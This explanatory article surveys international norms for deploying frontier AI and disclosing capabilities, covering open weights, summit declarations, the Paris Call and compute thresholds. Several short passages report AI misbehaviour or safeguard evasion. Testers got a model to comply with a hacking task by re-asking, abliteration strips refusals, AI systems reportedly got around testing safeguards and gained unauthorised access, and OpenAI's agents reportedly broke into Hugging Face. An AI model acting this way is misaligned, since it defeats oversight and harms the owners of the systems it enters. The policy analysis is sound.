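# International coordination of norms for AI deployment and capability disclosure

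## Frontier models, deployment and disclosure: the terms and the actors

International coordination of norms for AI deployment and capability disclosure is the attempt by governments and AI companies to agree on how developers may put the most capable AI models to use and what they must tell others about those models' abilities. It dates mainly from 2023, when Britain hosted the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety. It has produced little law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, found that efforts to manage AI risks remained largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes had begun to make some of them mandatory.

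A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, whereas a narrow system might only rank search results. "Near" leaves unclear whether a model three months behind the leader counts, so written rules usually set a threshold, either of computing power used in training or of tested ability. A model stops being a frontier model once better models overtake it, but it can still do everything it could before, such as help someone break into a hospital's network.

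### From training to open weights

An AI model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, which the developer sets through training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between adjustment and testing. The developer then builds a usable system by adding other parts, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. Testing the model alone can therefore give different results from testing the finished system, and a promise to "test the model" does not make clear which one the developer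 will test.

*Deployment* means putting a model to use, whether inside the company that made it or outside. Control slips away in steps:

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The teams that train and test it | Everything |
| Internal deployment | Employees, and other AI systems inside the company | Everything, often with lighter safeguards |
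| Limited access | Chosen customers, outside testers, government bodies | Who gets in, for how long and for what |
| Public access | Anyone with an account, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Monitoring, bans, repairs, withdrawal |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Licence terms, and little else |

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model before or without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why this stage deserves separate attention. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give them powers that no outside customer gets, such as reading private code or launching training runs. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead count a model as internally deployed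 if it does privileged work such as AI research or the upkeep of core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This broader definition includes a model on general sale that also writes its maker's training code, while the narrower one isolates the period when outsiders know least. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, disclosed that its staff had widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of the model's development.

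The choice of definition has legal consequences. Kwon and Casper read the European Union's AI Act as suggesting that it covers companies that put a system into service for their own use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most such models are not fully open source, because their developers don't release the training code and data. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went through the last two stages in quick succession. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot opened the model to paying users through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dates their publication to 4 November. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model during those twelve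 days, but nobody can now that the weights are public. Hosting sites can take down copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who has saved the file keeps it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses more than the ability to withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also gives up monitoring and the power to ban users. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training. AISI's testers sometimes did not even need to. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, they asked again a few times and it complied. Open weights also benefit users, who can run the model on their own machines without sending data to anyone and adapt it to a language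 or trade that large companies neglect. Some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to the weights.

Attackers can also steal model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed case up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A stolen frontier model would carry the same risks as an open-weight release, even though no one had decided to accept them.

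### Who builds them, and how far behind the open models are

Companies build nearly all of these models, and most of the companies are in the United States or China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Industry produced 87 of the year's notable models, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI produced the most with 19, ahead of Google (12), China's Alibaba (11), Anthropic (7) and xAI (5).

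"Notable" covers more models than "frontier", since a model can qualify as notable through historical interest or citations. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ranked models in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google came next with 50 points, against the leader's 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 46. An agreement among a handful of American companies would therefore have covered the highest-ranked models that month but not Kimi.

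The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on a broad measure of ability in December 2026. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common scale. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

Three months is probably the low end. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The gap also appears larger on private tests. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October so that most of it rested on private or held-out questions, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader went from 3 points to 12. That counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still a week from release; the best models already available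 for download trailed by 26 points. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. The difference is likely due to developers tuning models, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen.

The lag looks longer than three months for hacking, the ability that worries governments most immediately. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives six to seven months for October. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A rule that does not cover open-weight developers would delay the spread of a dangerous ability only by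 months.

### One promise in five forms

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is law. Norms may be unwritten, but written ones usually take one of four forms: a company's *voluntary pledge*, a *political declaration* by governments, a *national law*, or a *binding agreement*, which creates duties under international law. The form matters a great deal for a promise such as testing a model before release.

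| Form | How the promise might read | Who owes it, and to whom | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | "Responsible developers test before release." | Every developer, to its peers and the public | Criticism and lost trust |
| Voluntary pledge | "Our company will test each frontier model before releasing it." | The company, to the public or to the government that asked for the pledge | Embarrassment; the company may also rewrite the pledge |
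| Political declaration | "We affirm that developers should test frontier models before release." | The signing governments, to each other, as a matter of politics | Diplomatic complaint, with no claim in court |
| National law | "No developer shall release a frontier model without first testing it." | Developers under the state's jurisdiction, to that state | Fines, orders, lawsuits |
| Binding agreement | "Each party shall ensure that developers under its jurisdiction test frontier models before release." | Each state, to the other states that joined | Legal responsibility towards them; after a serious breach they may gain the right to suspend the agreement |

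In the last row, the company has no direct obligation. A treaty of this kind binds the state, which then has to pass its own law, so a government can breach the treaty by failing to stop a company from skipping the tests.

The line between voluntary and binding commitments is not always firm. In the United States, a company that advertises its testing and then skips it may face a case for deceiving consumers, which gives a voluntary pledge some legal force. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but those that sign use it to show that they comply with duties in the AI Act. A document's title also does not decide whether it binds states. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he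 had never meant to make one.

A binding commitment can also be weak. Under every wording in the table, a developer could find in testing that a model can plan a cyberattack from start to finish, release it the next morning and still comply fully.

### What a developer may do, what it must reveal, and how anyone would know

The gap in that promise comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether a developer has permission to train, use or release a model, and on what conditions. The second is what the developer must reveal. *Capability disclosure* means telling the public, a regulator or another state what a model can do, how the developer tested this and what risks follow. The third is how anyone would know whether the developer has complied. *Verification* means gathering evidence that a party is keeping an agreement, without relying on its word.

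California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets a developer use a model internally if it assesses and manages the risk of catastrophe. The developer must send the state a summary of those assessments every quarter and report serious incidents within 15 days. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in the law. The state receives confidential summaries without the underlying test data, and the law does not define which changes to a model require a new report between quarters. The law does protect employees who speak up, so they may be the most likely source of information that contradicts the developer's account. Kwon and Casper contrast the law with the rules for American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and for drug companies, which must submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing.

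A company can be secretive about how it built a model and fairly open about what the model can do. Stanford HAI describes the most capable models as now the least transparent, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. Yet Charnock and colleagues note that developers routinely publish scores on demanding tests of software and research skill when they release a frontier model. For most safety purposes, disclosing what a model can do matters more than disclosing how it was built.

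Disclosure can also differ by audience. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public high-level summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside reviewers through secure channels. That would protect trade secrets and keep useful information from attackers. But foreign governments would see only the public summary unless the regulator had agreed to share more.

### Why the matter crosses borders

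Foreign governments have reason to want more, because a model's effects reach beyond its developer's country. When Moonshot unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computing capacity within three days and it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) explained in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations host and modify the model, spreading it far beyond Moonshot's own machines.

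Both attackers and defenders can use open-weight models developed in other countries. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to develop working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, used the previous version, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The article also reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk did not cover open models.

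A developer can copy a model's capabilities without stealing the model by using *distillation*, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer can collect those answers from another country through ordinary paid access. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps developers catch up, but it cannot advance the frontier because it needs a better model to imitate.

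When a model's weights are open, a foreign government can test it without permission, which makes one part of coordination easier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A Chinese institute would need the developer's consent to examine an unreleased American model.

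## What governments and companies have agreed so far

Only one of the agreements so far is a treaty, and it has wide exemptions. The rest are political declarations or voluntary pledges. The table lists the treaty first, then the others from most to least specific.

| Agreement | Who joined | Notable absentees | Main promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signatures from the EU, US, UK, Canada, Japan and others | China, India | States will keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A report within two years of becoming a party |
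| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | February 2025, for the framework |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Nine governments and about ten companies | US, China, Google, Meta | Disclose capabilities; be able to shut models down | None |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments endorsed it; companies may follow it | China | Eleven actions, including public reports on capabilities | None |
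| Call for Control (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | A request for mandatory testing before release | None |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | Study the risks together and meet again | None |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | 61 countries, including China and India | US, UK | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | None |

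Once the convention is in force, breaching it will have legal consequences, but a signer that breaks any of the other promises will damage only its reputation unless a national law requires the same thing.

The United States and China have both joined only the vaguer government texts. Both signed the Bletchley declaration and endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Neither signed either of the two more demanding calls of autumn 2026. Companies from the two countries have agreed to common commitments more readily. At Seoul, Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, made the same pledges as OpenAI and Google.

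### A treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. A state signals its intent by signing and takes on the duties when it ratifies. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members, and it did not have them at the end of 2025.

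The convention applies mainly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party may either apply the convention's duties to other private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research and development is also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

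The convention offers little for frontier models, though it may matter a good deal for police or welfare systems that use AI. If a company trained a model that could break into hospital networks and used it only in-house for six months, the research exemption would probably cover the training. Whether it would also cover the internal deployment depends on what counts as "available for use". If an intelligence agency then borrowed the model, its government could invoke the national-security exemption. Parties are supposed to exchange relevant information as appropriate, but this falls far short of a duty to tell other states what the model can do.

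### From Bletchley to Paris, 2023–2025

The first intergovernmental text on frontier models came from the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signers agreed that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks and keep meeting, but not to restrain any developer. These commitments led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

Days earlier, the G7 group of wealthy democracies had endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for developers under its Hiroshima process. The code already includes the basic idea of capability disclosure, that developers should publicly report what their systems can do, where they fall short and which uses are inappropriate. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, began collecting companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about the code, and 20 organisations took part in the first round.

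Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and to set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risks below those thresholds, and to publish a framework covering these commitments before the next summit. Each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models without either breaking its commitments.

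That next summit, in Paris in February 2025, shifted the focus from safety to investment and access. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries signed its statement, whose priorities included making AI more accessible. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Vice President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The British government cited national security and global governance. In a letter to a fellow peer that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government had agreed with much of the declaration but thought it did not provide enough practical clarity.

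People who wanted stricter rules also criticised the statement. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes the summit as a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. One government that opposed regulation and another that wanted more substance both declined to sign, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of what a declaration achieves.

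### The diplomacy of 2026

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 kept to the broad approach. More than 80 countries sent official delegations, and the final declaration had seven themes, or "chakras", such as democratising AI resources. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, summed up its view in the title of its newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

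At the G7 summit in Evian in June, President Emmanuel Macron urged the democracies to regulate advanced AI together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an international forum where countries could draw up guardrails, and argued that safety should not be left to technology companies. A week earlier, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, a decision that overshadowed the discussion, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. The United States had shown that it could restrict deployment across borders within days, without consulting the allies who lost access.

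The United Nations has so far mainly provided forums for discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI and cannot impose duties on anyone. The Security Council can impose duties, but the United States and China each have a veto. The Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026. The French foreign minister looks back on that session in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), and the signers of the Paris Call later cited it as groundwork for cooperation.

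Two days before that session, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They called on companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also called on governments to share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

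This is the most ambitious of the government texts, but it contains only requests. The leaders ask companies to accept "mandatory" testing without promising to pass the laws that would make it mandatory. No company signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, whereas the Finnish list has 20 plus the European Commission. The counts may differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, or because the call was open to late endorsements. France did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, and hosted its own call seven weeks later.

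The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had not signed in September either, told reporters that week that he wanted to broker a larger, global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres pressed states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year (Euronews, *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial*, 2026). That is very fast compared with the Council of Europe convention, which took more than a year to get its first five ratifications.

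### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is the latest text that governments and companies signed together, but its published versions differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil-society groups and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Sakana AI). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

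Although the text is about making reports comparable, its own wording varies between versions. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text does not. The difference changes no commitment, because the word appears only in the preamble.

In the table below, "promised" means the signers commit themselves, "qualified" means they leave themselves a way out, and "recognised" means they only acknowledge a problem or an aim.

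| Subject | Who | Strength | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | All signers | Promised | Who writes it, and by when |
| Publishing evaluation findings in a standard format and a shared repository | All signers | Qualified: "non-sensitive" findings only | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Compliance with national safety standards, with independent evaluation | All signers | Promised | What happens where a state has no standards |
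| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | Recognised | Whether any law will change |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Promised | When, to whom and in how much detail |
| Supporting tests by independent evaluators | Developers | Qualified: "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who judges what is appropriate |
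| Mechanisms to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Developers | Promised, for operations "within their control" | When to use them |
| The danger that users strip out a model's safeguards | Developers | Recognised | What to do about it |
| Continuous monitoring, internal attack tests and protected reporting lines | Developers | Recognised | Whether a company must have them |
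| A governance structure with independent oversight | Developers | Qualified: they commit to "working on" it | When it must exist |
| Sharing information about serious incidents | All signers | Promised in general, with the details only recognised | What to report, and how fast |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Promised | When they will open |

The promise to disclose capabilities has no "where appropriate" qualifier, but it is the least new of the promises, since the Hiroshima code contained much the same idea three years earlier. The shutdown clause goes further because it also covers training and internal deployment. It is limited to what is "within their control", so it can do little about open-weight models. The developers who signed acknowledge the danger of *abliteration*, which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but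 they promise nothing specific in response.

The clause on outside testing has two qualifications that companies could use to avoid it. Developers support such testing where it is appropriate and proportionate, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that refusing is its existing practice. On incidents, the signers recognise only the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The clause on common evaluations is easier to act on because it can rely on the existing network of government testing institutes. The United States belongs to that network, according to the UK government, and could take part in the technical work without signing anything.

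Like a bare promise to test, the Paris Call sets no level of danger at which a company must delay release. A signer that finds its new model can plan a cyberattack must disclose this at some point and be able to turn the model off, but it can still release the model the next day. The company also decides for itself whether an outside test is appropriate. A national standard could stop the release, but that limit would come from the standard rather than the Paris Call.

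The Paris Call has weaker provisions on testing than the Call for Control, and most of the governments that signed the Call for Control in September did not sign it. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. Germany, Singapore and the European Commission are among those that signed only the Call for Control. But companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, although the United States did not sign.

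### Do soft agreements harden?

According to Stanciuc, CeSIA complains that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. The group had already helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), whose supporters argued that only an international agreement could ensure that AI is developed and deployed safely. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no one may allow. Governments had not agreed on any by early December 2026.

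Voluntary agreements can prepare the way for binding ones. A company that has to write a safety framework hires people to run it and learns what testing costs. Legislators then have a working practice to copy, and companies that already follow it have less reason to fight a law that makes their competitors do the same. Something similar happened with hazardous chemicals. In 1989 two UN bodies began a voluntary scheme under which countries received information about these chemicals and could refuse imports. It became the Rotterdam Convention, which governments adopted in 1998 and which entered into force in 2004. That took 15 years, which is a very long time in AI, and some voluntary agreements never become binding. Governments adopted non-binding principles on forests in 1992 and still have no global forest treaty.

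The Seoul pledges are the best test within AI because they were specific and enough time has passed to check them. Companies did fairly well at keeping the promise to publish a framework. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signers with one by March 2025. Mistral AI and the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax were not among them. The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to act, since Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft, and took six months to finish it after promising to do so within three. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge deserves less credit for theirs.

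The record on transparency is harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Nobody could settle the dispute, because the signers had promised transparency without setting a deadline for reporting on each model or appointing anyone to judge compliance.

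The most important pledge is to hold back dangerous models. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards suffice. The developer can also change the threshold later. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This may be a sensible response to competition, but it makes the pledge weaker when developers are racing each other.

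Governments did worse than the companies. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, with proposals due before the Paris summit, but the summit's statement contained no proposed thresholds.

Parts of the companies' pledges have since become law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Its legislative findings describe such frameworks as an existing industry practice that some developers follow inadequately. The reply to CeSIA expects voluntary commitments to harden into law in this way. SB 53 does not set a danger level at which a developer must stop. A company that writes a stopping rule into its framework must follow it, but can change the rule if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

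The EU went further with the code of practice for its AI Act, which commits signers to proceed with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. This comes close to the Seoul pledge, though the developer still does much of the judging. Most large American developers signed the code. Meta, which had made the Seoul pledges, refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse the code must still comply with the Act. According to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, have their models evaluated, order corrections and, as a last resort, fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. CeSIA doubts whether the Commission will use these powers, and it has joined six other European organisations in writing to the Commission's president to ask for the law to be applied.

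The Seoul commitments cannot have caused the EU's AI Act, because the EU's governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies announced the commitments. At most, the commitments shaped the code that filled in the Act's details a year later. California's law is stronger evidence that the voluntary commitments led to binding rules, although its legislators could also have learned from frameworks that companies wrote before the Seoul summit.

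Governments can also undo the shift from voluntary commitments to binding rules. In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about testing. That October President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

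The reply to CeSIA is half right. Soft pledges have helped produce binding rules within some jurisdictions, mostly about publishing documents, but none of the Seoul pledges has become a duty that one state owes another. Capability disclosure and the standard format for evaluation results are the parts of the Paris Call most likely to become binding within jurisdictions, because a regulator can ask to see both. The signers set no deadline for either, although the most successful Seoul pledge had one.

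## Which models an agreement covers

Any agreement about frontier models needs a rule for deciding which models it covers. Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed four kinds of rule, based on the computation used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, the size of its developer, or a list of red lines.

| Rule | What counts | Who measures it | When they know | Wrongly includes | Misses |
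|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in training | The developer | Before training starts | Large models with modest abilities | Efficient, distilled or specialised models |
| Tested capability | Success at dangerous tasks | The developer, or outside testers | Mostly after training | Models that pass a test but fail in real conditions | Models whose testers did not bring out their full ability |
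| Developer size | Revenue or spending | Accountants | After the financial year ends | Harmless models from big companies | Strong models from small companies |
| Red lines | A forbidden use or behaviour | Whoever investigates | Often after the event | Ordinary automation, if the wording is loose | Dangers nobody listed |

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce that risk, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users.

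California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. Its most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

Compute is attractive mainly because a developer can calculate it in advance. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Outsiders can make a rougher estimate from the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second reach the threshold in about a month.

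The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider when it reviews SB 53's definitions, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two, but it is less clear that outsiders can verify how much compute a developer used. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026).

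Training compute is a proxy for how dangerous a model is. President Biden's 2023 order set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since a specialised model might help design a pathogen with a thousandth of the compute. SB 53 has no separate threshold for biological models.

California's threshold may soon change. The department's first report on the definitions is due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on it. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵, and it used that figure in a draft federal bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that both this draft and a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override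 the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### How progress undermines a fixed line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than that (reply to backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

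SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, so a developer could have to report on one model but not on another that is nearly as capable. Kaplan expects this gap in coverage to widen. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, although it would still need vast amounts of compute for experiments.

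The reason is better algorithms and data, which let developers get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one ability score, *C*, to each model, so that they could compare models that had never sat the same test. They then related ability to training compute, *F*:

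*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability a developer gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family use the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

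At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶/6ᵗ after *t* years, or about 1.7×10²⁵ after one year and 2.8×10²⁴ after two. The requirement drops below 10²⁵ after ln 10/ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. By then, a new model as capable as one that only just triggers California's law today would fall below even the EU's threshold.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, and the choice of Llama family alone changes the answer a lot:

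| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time to pass below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4× | 2.5×10²⁵ | 6.3×10²⁴ | 20 months |
| Average of three families | 6× | 1.7×10²⁵ | 2.8×10²⁴ | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20× | 5×10²⁴ | 2.5×10²³ | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50, where 1 means the cost does not fall at all. They also assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, but Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, the cost of an ability may fall more slowly as it approaches what small developers can afford. Distillation has the opposite effect, because distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out, can need far less compute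 of their own.

Even with these caveats, a fixed threshold is a poor way to track a given level of danger. A threshold might still suit an agreement meant to cover only the leading developers, but it should then move with their training runs, which could mean raising it. Legislators rarely say whether they want to track a level of danger or the leading developers.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to lowering the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he said on 30 November that 10²⁵ is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden small developers with costs that large ones can easily absorb. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the first point, because most of the year's Claude models were less than ten times above 10²⁵, if above it at all. The point about costs still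 holds, because more small companies will cross any fixed threshold as chips improve and budgets grow.

### Compute after pre-training

A growing share of models' capability comes from training done after pre-training, so SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (the part of post-training that uses rewards) when it counts training compute. The AI Act's preamble also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

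Neither law counts the compute a model spends when answering. A model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if its user runs many attempts and keeps the best. Epoch AI's researchers built their Firefox attacks after GLM-5.3's training had ended, so no training threshold would have counted that work. Adding the compute spent on answering to the total would not help much, because the amount depends on the user and nobody knows it in advance.

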